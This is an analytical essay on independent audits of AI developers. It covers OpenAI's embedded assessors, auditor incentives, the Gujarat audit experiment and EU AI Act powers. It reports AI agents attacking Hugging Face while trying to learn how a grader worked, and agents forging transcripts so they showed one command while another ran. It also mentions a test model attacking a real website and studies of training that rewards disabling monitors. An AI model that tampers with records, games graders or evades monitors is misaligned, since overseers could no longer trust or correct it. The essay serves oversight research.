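The access OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo comes close to what an auditor would need to check Larkfield's claim. UA.News reports that the access lets Apollo see the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning, and query intermediate checkpoints. Apollo will first examine whether training rewarded subversion. It will also assess whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

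The agreement's limits are mostly on Apollo's access to OpenAI's work. It covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo would find a breach hard to spot, since a damaging record could easily contain a trade secret too. Apollo's main protection is what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under and how they limited its work. Apollo will list in each report the questions it could not assess.

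METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, but only within the one run. It had proposed a wide survey of misalignment, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement, and had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope. A single run is a sensible place to start, and the largest one is probably the most informative choice, but METR's first assessment could miss an agent misbehaving in a smaller experiment, as happened before the Hugging Face attack.

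Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader). OpenAI selects which tests Transluce sees, so if Transluce finds no test for some kind of deception, it will need to establish whether OpenAI has none or left it out. Transluce can request more material as it goes, and will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how any refusals affected its conclusions. It can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly.

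The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive term that either Apollo or Transluce has disclosed. If Transluce found something alarming in an internal research model like the one behind the July attack, the public would not read about it in the report. The committee would still receive the complete, unredacted findings and could halt a release, but outsiders would not be able to tell whether it had done anything.

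Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit. Its researchers will study models' internals to monitor training and help OpenAI debug it, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This could make the models safer without giving anyone outside the company much new evidence. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to the tests and information on how test results affect release decisions.

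### Publishing what employees say

Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof before it publishes what employees say. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

A Larkfield engineer might tell an assessor that somebody turned off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down the run. The assessor would first ask Larkfield to confirm this. If the company does, the assessor can publish it as an official statement, which is stronger evidence than one engineer's memory. If Larkfield declines, the assessor can look for a gap in the monitor's logs and publish based on that. If the monitor kept no logs while it was off, or Larkfield treats the logs as secret, the assessor can say only that Larkfield would not confirm something, and how much that weakens the report.

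There is a reasonable case for the rule, since employees misremember things, some have grudges, and a company has some right to object when an assessor publishes a rumour as a finding. But interviews are most valuable for facts that nobody wrote down. The assessor has no independent source for those facts, so the company's refusal is decisive. A better rule might let the assessor publish an unconfirmed account, labelled as such, alongside the company's response, as newspapers routinely do.

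The conditions on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees may matter just as much. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), there must also be a record of formal conversations. An engineer who knows this, and knows that OpenAI may have to confirm what they say, has good reason to keep to safe subjects. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information with outside collaborators, which is unlikely to have reassured other employees.

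### How close is this to an employee's access?

The access developers have granted by agreement is not very close to an employee's. Transluce describes the access under its own agreement as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. On 29 September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later, it accepted a pilot with "scoped rules of access".

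METR offered a more precise standard in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. It wouldn't necessarily include the company's finances or its customers' data, which an employee who studies alignment may not see, but it would go well beyond a sample of outputs and checkpoints from a single run.

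Critics of the November agreements mostly object that the scopes are narrow, that OpenAI approves the people whom assessors interview, and that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. In an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also asked what kind of employee would have no access to Slack, the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers and previously OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, objected that the company was hiring auditors "to do a specific job".

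The lack of access to internal messages is probably the biggest loss. An assessor can request a log only after learning that it exists, and engineers would be likely to mention it in messages to each other. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they happened to notice gaps in the data. Messages from the engineers who assembled the data might have revealed those gaps on the first day. OpenAI's reluctance to open all its messages is understandable, because they contain much personal and commercial information. A search tool limited to channels about training and incidents would meet much of the need.

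thezvi adds that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is largely right. Apollo will see how OpenAI responded to some warning signs, because its access includes records of interventions. But nobody has the task of going through OpenAI's published commitments and checking each one against the company's records, which is what an auditor in the ordinary sense would do.

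Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that no investigation is truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. Nearly all financial audits would meet that standard, because auditors of public companies have rights that a client cannot negotiate away, but nearly every AI assessment so far would fail it. The criticism is therefore fair, but it applies to voluntary AI assessments in general, not only to OpenAI's.

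OpenAI responded that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. In a statement to NPR, the company said that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and to share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for obtaining statements about what assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its key safety claims.

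The point about standards is partly true. No standard is generally accepted, but several had been proposed by November, including one by METR. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, had published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document how it worked. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed an open letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. But there was no standard when Altman made his promise either, so the lack of one does not explain why OpenAI offered less than he promised.

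Some evidence supports the claim that access will deepen. In the Hugging Face investigation, two METR staff members and one researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site, at most 18 working days in total. Six people from Apollo working full time for four months would have roughly 500 working days. The planned second Transluce assessment is also broader than the first.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

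The first public test of this arrangement came within three weeks, in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's entire scope as part of one model's training. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that this interpretation could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

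Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. According to Infobae, he said that the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. He confirmed that the run used reinforcement learning, so it is apparently the one METR is examining.

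If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo cannot do what it set out to do. The records of one stage of training would let it find out whether that stage rewarded subversion, but not whether an earlier or later stage did. It could also test the resulting checkpoints and examine whether the model's reasoning was readable at that point. But it could say almost nothing about whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, because training records do not show what agents did when OpenAI's staff used them. Nightingale reached a similar view in a memo, predicting that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

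If Chen is right, this is only the start of the assessment, and Apollo may get the rest over the following months. The agreement does provide for two stages. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether Apollo reached a firm limit or complained early in the hope of getting more access. A public log of what Apollo requested and what OpenAI granted, like the one Transluce has promised for its own pilot, would make this much easier to judge.

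## What makes an outside auditor's findings reliable?

Even if Apollo gets everything it asks OpenAI for, readers will still have to decide how far to trust its report. An auditor with excellent access may not have enough time to find problems, or may leave them out of its report because it depends too heavily on the company.

### When the client chooses the auditor

Suppose Larkfield hires an auditor, who discovers that the coding run rewarded agents for disabling their monitor. If the auditor says so, Larkfield may hire somebody else next year. Call the profit the auditor would lose V, the chance that somebody later exposes a false report q, and the cost of exposure to the auditor L. An auditor who cared only about money would tell the truth when

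q × L > V

If the auditor expects to make $1 million a year from Larkfield for five years, V is $5 million. Exposure might cost the auditor $20 million in business from other clients, but if the chance of exposure is only 5%, q × L is $1 million and the auditor does better by keeping quiet. Reporting would be the better choice if q rose to 30%, which would make q × L $6 million, or if Larkfield lost the power to replace the auditor, which would bring V close to zero.

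This kind of audit can fail even when all the auditors are honest. "Subversion" is a vague word, and three firms might sincerely disagree about how many of Larkfield's outputs count as subversive. Larkfield can then hire the firm that interprets the word most narrowly.

### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest evidence on what makes auditors' findings reliable comes from industrial pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state where highly polluting plants must submit an audit every year (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

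Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, and many auditors were apparently inventing readings.

The researchers moved about half of the experiment's 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about 10 days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

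The researchers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of that limit. In the repeat measurements, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

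Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain this drop, because 15 of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems at once, and those same firms reported more violations at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Part of this estimate comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

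Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. In the inequality, the lottery and the flat fee cut V, the repeat visits raised q, and the bonus raised L. They argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat visits, a plant could still bribe its auditor, and without the lottery, an auditor could still win business through a reputation for leniency. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for its effect.

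### How much of this applies to AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries. Still, the same audit firms behaved differently under different terms, and that probably matters for AI too. It suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from Larkfield would help more than finding Larkfield a reputable one.

The repeat checks are harder to copy for AI audits. A particle reading can be compared with a legal limit, and two engineers with the same equipment should get similar numbers. For Larkfield, a second team could rescore a random 20% of the outputs that the auditor examined. If the auditor had misreported 10 of them, the second team would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of catching at least one. But an AI auditor who wants to please a client is more likely to leave out an awkward question than to misreport an answer, and rescoring the same outputs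 would not reveal that. To find such omissions, the second team would have to draw its own samples and choose its own questions.

A lottery also works better with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas few groups can examine a frontier training run. The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the study, the regulator cut off the water or electricity of roughly 10% of them. No AI audit is publicly known to have had consequences like that.

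### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, because METR took no fee. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR did accept API credits from OpenAI and spent roughly $400,000 of them on the investigation. The credits are a fairly minor worry, since they paid for the work itself. METR's dependence on OpenAI for future access is a bigger one, and METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with developers. METR therefore had less incentive to favor OpenAI than a paid auditor would, but it still had some.

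The researchers also had only six days on site, split into three short visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of working days to read them all.

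The researchers therefore had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A transcript showed an attacking agent submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but the agent that analysed it did not clearly identify this as deceptive. Mother Jones reported that one of the researchers later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

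GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not find the model lying in the analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed. A model from another developer might have been safer, but OpenAI would have had to let that developer's systems process its transcripts.

Some of the evidence was unreliable because the attacking agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful tampering might have escaped notice. The agents mistakenly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, which helps explain both the tampering and the attack. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers.

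METR did a good job of checking whether its records were complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched its transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. It could do this because on its last visit it had a fuller set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search. The earlier set held about 285, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of intrusion. The researchers learned only on the last visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had directed hundreds of others.

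OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including a search for the training runs responsible, could take weeks or months.

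The report is therefore fairly good evidence of what the agents did. Its account of why they did it is weaker, because it relies more on AI agents' summaries of long chains of reasoning. The report contains almost nothing about the causes in training. Nobody has repeated the work from the raw records the way the engineers in Gujarat did.

### Who should pay?

According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will instead directly fund the work of its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's Faculty, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

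Anthropic and Accenture were already running a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. If a harsh report from Faculty damaged that relationship, Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation contract. But a company of Accenture's size can survive losing a client more easily than a small non-profit can. The deal is also not exclusive. Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators, and says Accenture will also work with Anthropic's competitors, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

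On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on what makes an evaluator independent. AFP reports that they wrote that no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator, and that evaluators should have no other significant business with these companies and should not accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. The payment condition is weaker than it looks, because a fixed annual fee would meet it even if the client could refuse to renew the contract after a bad report.

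METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. CNBC (2026) reports that it still raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A developer can also influence the text of an evaluation it doesn't pay for. Tom's Guide reports that when METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final version.

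Anthropic says that funding for evaluations should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom wants governments to license evaluators, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to keep the labs' business.

A pooled fund would resemble the one in Gujarat, although researchers raised the money there, so the experiment did not test a levy on industry. The cost need not be a serious obstacle. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each paid $5 million a year, the fund would have $30 million a year, about a fifth of the computing cost of one 10^26 FLOP training run. Choosing the auditors is the bigger difficulty. If Larkfield paid into the fund but still picked its own auditor, it would keep most of its influence over the auditor.

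### The employees OpenAI dismissed

Auditors also rely on employees being willing to talk to them. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC the reason was "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

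Both accounts could be true, since an employee might break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something useful. The public statements do not include the information the employees shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI treated them fairly.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make staff less candid with auditors. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had put together the data it supplied. Before the audit starts, Larkfield could reduce the problem by agreeing with its auditor on a written list of what staff may discuss and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

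### Risks that audits create

An auditor can also cause harm directly. The accidents at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Irregular both began with how the testers had set up their environments.

The institute had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed several systems as out of bounds but did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed. Irregular had meant to run its tests offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the tests connected. A fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

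Both testers had reduced the models' safeguards, so everyone else was protected mainly by the testers' own containment. A simple precaution is to have someone outside the testing team try to reach the internet from inside the environment before the agents start. OpenAI responded to the accidents by promising to review how it agrees with its testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping conditions. The review is sensible, but it could give OpenAI more control over tests that are supposed to be independent.

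Auditors may also attract thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and each new agreement for deeper access makes it a more valuable target. This strengthens the case for keeping the most sensitive records on the developer's premises, even though that limits the auditor.

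### Private auditors or public inspectors?

Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by doing the audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit regimes, mostly American, to see when governments do this. The cases include aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and companies' annual accounts.

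Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were severe or poorly understood, the evidence was sensitive and expensive to check, and a few companies dominated the market. Aviation and nuclear cybersecurity fit this description. Private auditors do most of the auditing of radio devices and annual accounts, where there is far more to check and a mistake usually does less damage.

Stein and colleagues use this pattern to propose how public bodies and private firms should divide the work of auditing AI. They want public bodies directly involved in tests that need access to a model's internals or concern critical risks, such as those to national security. Private firms under public oversight could check a developer's governance and security, and run standard tests through an API. Under this scheme, officials would take part in any examination of the internals of Larkfield's model,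 while a private firm could check whether Larkfield followed its own incident procedures.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing. They call the estimate rough, and it is based on an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, which has grown considerably since. Public bodies also find it hard to expand quickly, so Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies to call on.

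Their study describes who audits what, but does not measure whether the audits work. It assumes that a regime suited to its industry's conditions will be effective, so it cannot show that public inspectors' findings would be more reliable than those of private auditors. Gujarat's experience gives some reason to doubt that they would be, because the state's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 after inspections by officials had seemed to fail. The accident at the UK's institute also shows that a public body can lose control of a test.

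Stein and colleagues also consider a middle option, in which a public body appoints private specialists. This is close to the system that worked in Gujarat. It is probably the most practical option for AI, because the developer doesn't choose its auditor and the government doesn't have to employ every expert. The government would still need enough technical staff to choose the auditors well and repeat some of their work.

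## What can the European Commission demand under the AI Act?

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already appoint outside specialists to examine a developer's model, much as Stein and colleagues suggest. Since 2 August 2026 it can also fine a developer that refuses them access. Both powers apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, under which a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

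The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP across all stages. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Larkfield's planned run of 10^26 FLOP would be ten times the threshold.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires Larkfield to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether Larkfield is complying. It doesn't need to suspect a breach first. It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. To check how Larkfield assessed the risks of its reinforcement learning run, the Commission could probably ask for the reward code, samples of the agents' outputs and records of interventions.

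Article 91 obliges the developer of an AI model to supply the information the Commission requests, and the Commission can fine it for failing to. The Commission headed its first requests "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer. A company has no obligation to answer a simple request when the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, is investigating finished AI systems (products built on models), according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

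Larkfield writes the answers itself, so it could leave out a training run. To help uncover such omissions, the Commission has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer can use the channel without Larkfield's approval, whereas an OpenAI employee needs OpenAI's approval to talk to Apollo.

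### Evaluation by the Commission

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when an Article 91 request has produced too little information, or to investigate a systemic risk across the EU, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

The article mentions access through APIs, source code and other technical means. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on 20 July, this could include the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing, which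 addresses Brundage and colleagues' worry that a company could watch an auditor's tests.

On paper, this is the employee-level access that OpenAI promised in September and did not give its assessors in November. The Commission must show that the access it requests suits the purpose of the evaluation. The rules concern access to a model, so Larkfield might argue that they don't cover the graders that scored the model during training. That argument is fairly weak, because the rules refer to employees' access and the Commission has a separate power to request documents. None of these provisions mentions entering premises or interviewing staff.

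The Commission can choose its experts through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the people who know how to do the work. Apollo, METR and Transluce, for example, all made agreements with OpenAI in November. A developer can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

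### Mitigation, withdrawal and recall

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand that Larkfield fix its documentation or copyright policy, or appoint a representative in the EU. It can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If Larkfield offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding.

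The Commission can also require Larkfield to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. Article 93 requires these steps to be "necessary and appropriate" but doesn't require an evaluation first, though a court would presumably expect strong evidence. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall is supposed to stop people who already have the model from using it. Larkfield could do both by switching off an API, but it couldn't recall a model that people had downloaded.

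Article 94 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*) gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. The Commission must state its reasons and, unless the matter is urgent, give the developer at least 10 working days to comment before it acts.

The implementing rules let the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases once it has preliminary grounds to find a breach. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power the Act does not grant, and that argument might succeed.

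### What refusal costs

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information, ignores a measure under Article 93 or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million.

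Before fining Larkfield, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. Larkfield can see the documents behind the findings with other companies' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the removed parts. Larkfield can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A developer with a valuable secret might prefer to pay the fine. Article 101 refers in passing to periodic penalties, which would build up for as long as a refusal lasted, but sets no rate for them. The threat of losing EU sales is probably more persuasive. If Larkfield earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, that would cost it €4 billion a year, nearly seven times the maximum fine.

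The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. This leaves plenty of time to examine a training run after it ends, but Articles 91 and 92 don't oblige Larkfield to keep its checkpoints in the meantime.

### Do these powers reach a run in progress?

The AI Act leaves it uncertain whether the Commission can evaluate models before release, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that it can.

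Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Articles 91 to 93 apply to the "provider" of a model, and a company becomes the provider by placing the model on the EU market. On a literal reading, Larkfield could train for three months without having any obligations to the Commission.

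But other parts of the Act would make little sense if nothing before a model's release were covered. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Larkfield's run would pass that point after about ten days. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate their compute before pretraining starts, so Larkfield's two weeks would begin before the run did. Larkfield would have to report its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it was calculated. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to notify it.

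Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins when its large pretraining run starts, and developers should assess and reduce systemic risks continuously from then on. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also said that the rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But the guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

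The best way to reconcile these provisions is probably to read a developer's duties as starting before release for any model it intends to sell in the EU. This reading gives the notification duty a purpose without ignoring Article 2(8). The Commission would then learn about Larkfield's run at the start and could examine the training once the model was on sale. Demanding an unreleased checkpoint under Article 92 would still be risky for the Commission, since Larkfield could reply that it was not yet the model's provider.

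The Commission has a much better case when the model is already on sale. Suppose Larkfield sells a coding agent in Europe and then starts another reinforcement learning run on the same base model. The guidelines treat any further development by the same company as part of the original model's life cycle, so the Commission could ask about the new run while it was still going. Larkfield might answer that the new version is a research prototype, but the guidelines state that stages of development are not separate models. If the Commission is right, its powers are clearest for the kind of run in which agents have escaped and weakest for a new pretraining run, which starts a new model.

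### Models used only inside the company

A developer can't avoid the Act just by keeping a model in-house. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, exempt a developer's own model only if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Freshfields, a law firm, describes similar examples in the Commission's guidelines.

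If an unreleased Larkfield model screened job applicants in Germany, it would affect their rights, so the Commission could treat it as on the market. An unreleased model that answered every customer's questions would probably count too, because the service depends on it. A model that only helped engineers design its successor probably would not count, even though this is one of the internal uses that worry Apollo most.

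If a purely internal agent escaped and stole Europeans' personal data, Larkfield would have affected people's rights, but only by accident, and the escape would be hard to describe as supplying the model to the EU market. Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the Act, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Commission's legal authority would therefore be uncertain if it relied on the escape alone.

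### What the Code of Practice asks for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out much of what the Commission expects from developers. The code is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter asks developers of systemic-risk models to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation for a given risk if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

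After release, signatories agree to give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Again, this doesn't apply if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one. Signatories also agree to run lighter tests during development, for example each time training has used a certain amount of compute. Larkfield can run these tests itself, without giving outsiders any view of the training run.

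The exception for developers that find no evaluator could matter a lot, because few groups can do this work and the code's example of a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer also chooses the evaluator, which leaves the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat. An expert appointed by the Commission under Article 92 would not depend on Larkfield for future contracts. The code provides for evaluators to test the model, so a company could follow it without showing anyone how it rewarded its agents.

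OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that have signed the code of practice. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories are still subject to Articles 91 to 93. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show another way of meeting them.

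### Enforcement since August 2026

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice for checking compliance and says it may use its formal powers where these dialogues are not enough.

The Commission used the first of those powers within a month. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU, so his date is probably more reliable. He says developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce risks.

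Mondaq reports that the Commission sent two sets of requests. One asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. Arab 48 instead says the 30 companies were asked about safety. Mondaq's account is more detailed and separates the two groups, so the number of companies that had to answer questions about outside evaluations is probably unknown. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not mean that it has found a breach.

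On 11 September, after the OpenAI incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself. Its evaluators would then not need to rely on a developer's equipment, but the environments could leak, as the accident at the UK's institute showed.

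In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. By early December it had apparently not announced an Article 92 evaluation, an order to withdraw a model or a fine under Article 101. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and it might have begun an evaluation confidentially. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the rules.

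### A model trained abroad and never sold in Europe

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. If Larkfield trained its model in Texas and sold it in France, the Commission could ask about the Texas training run. Larkfield would also have to appoint a representative in the EU before it began selling there. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received requests.

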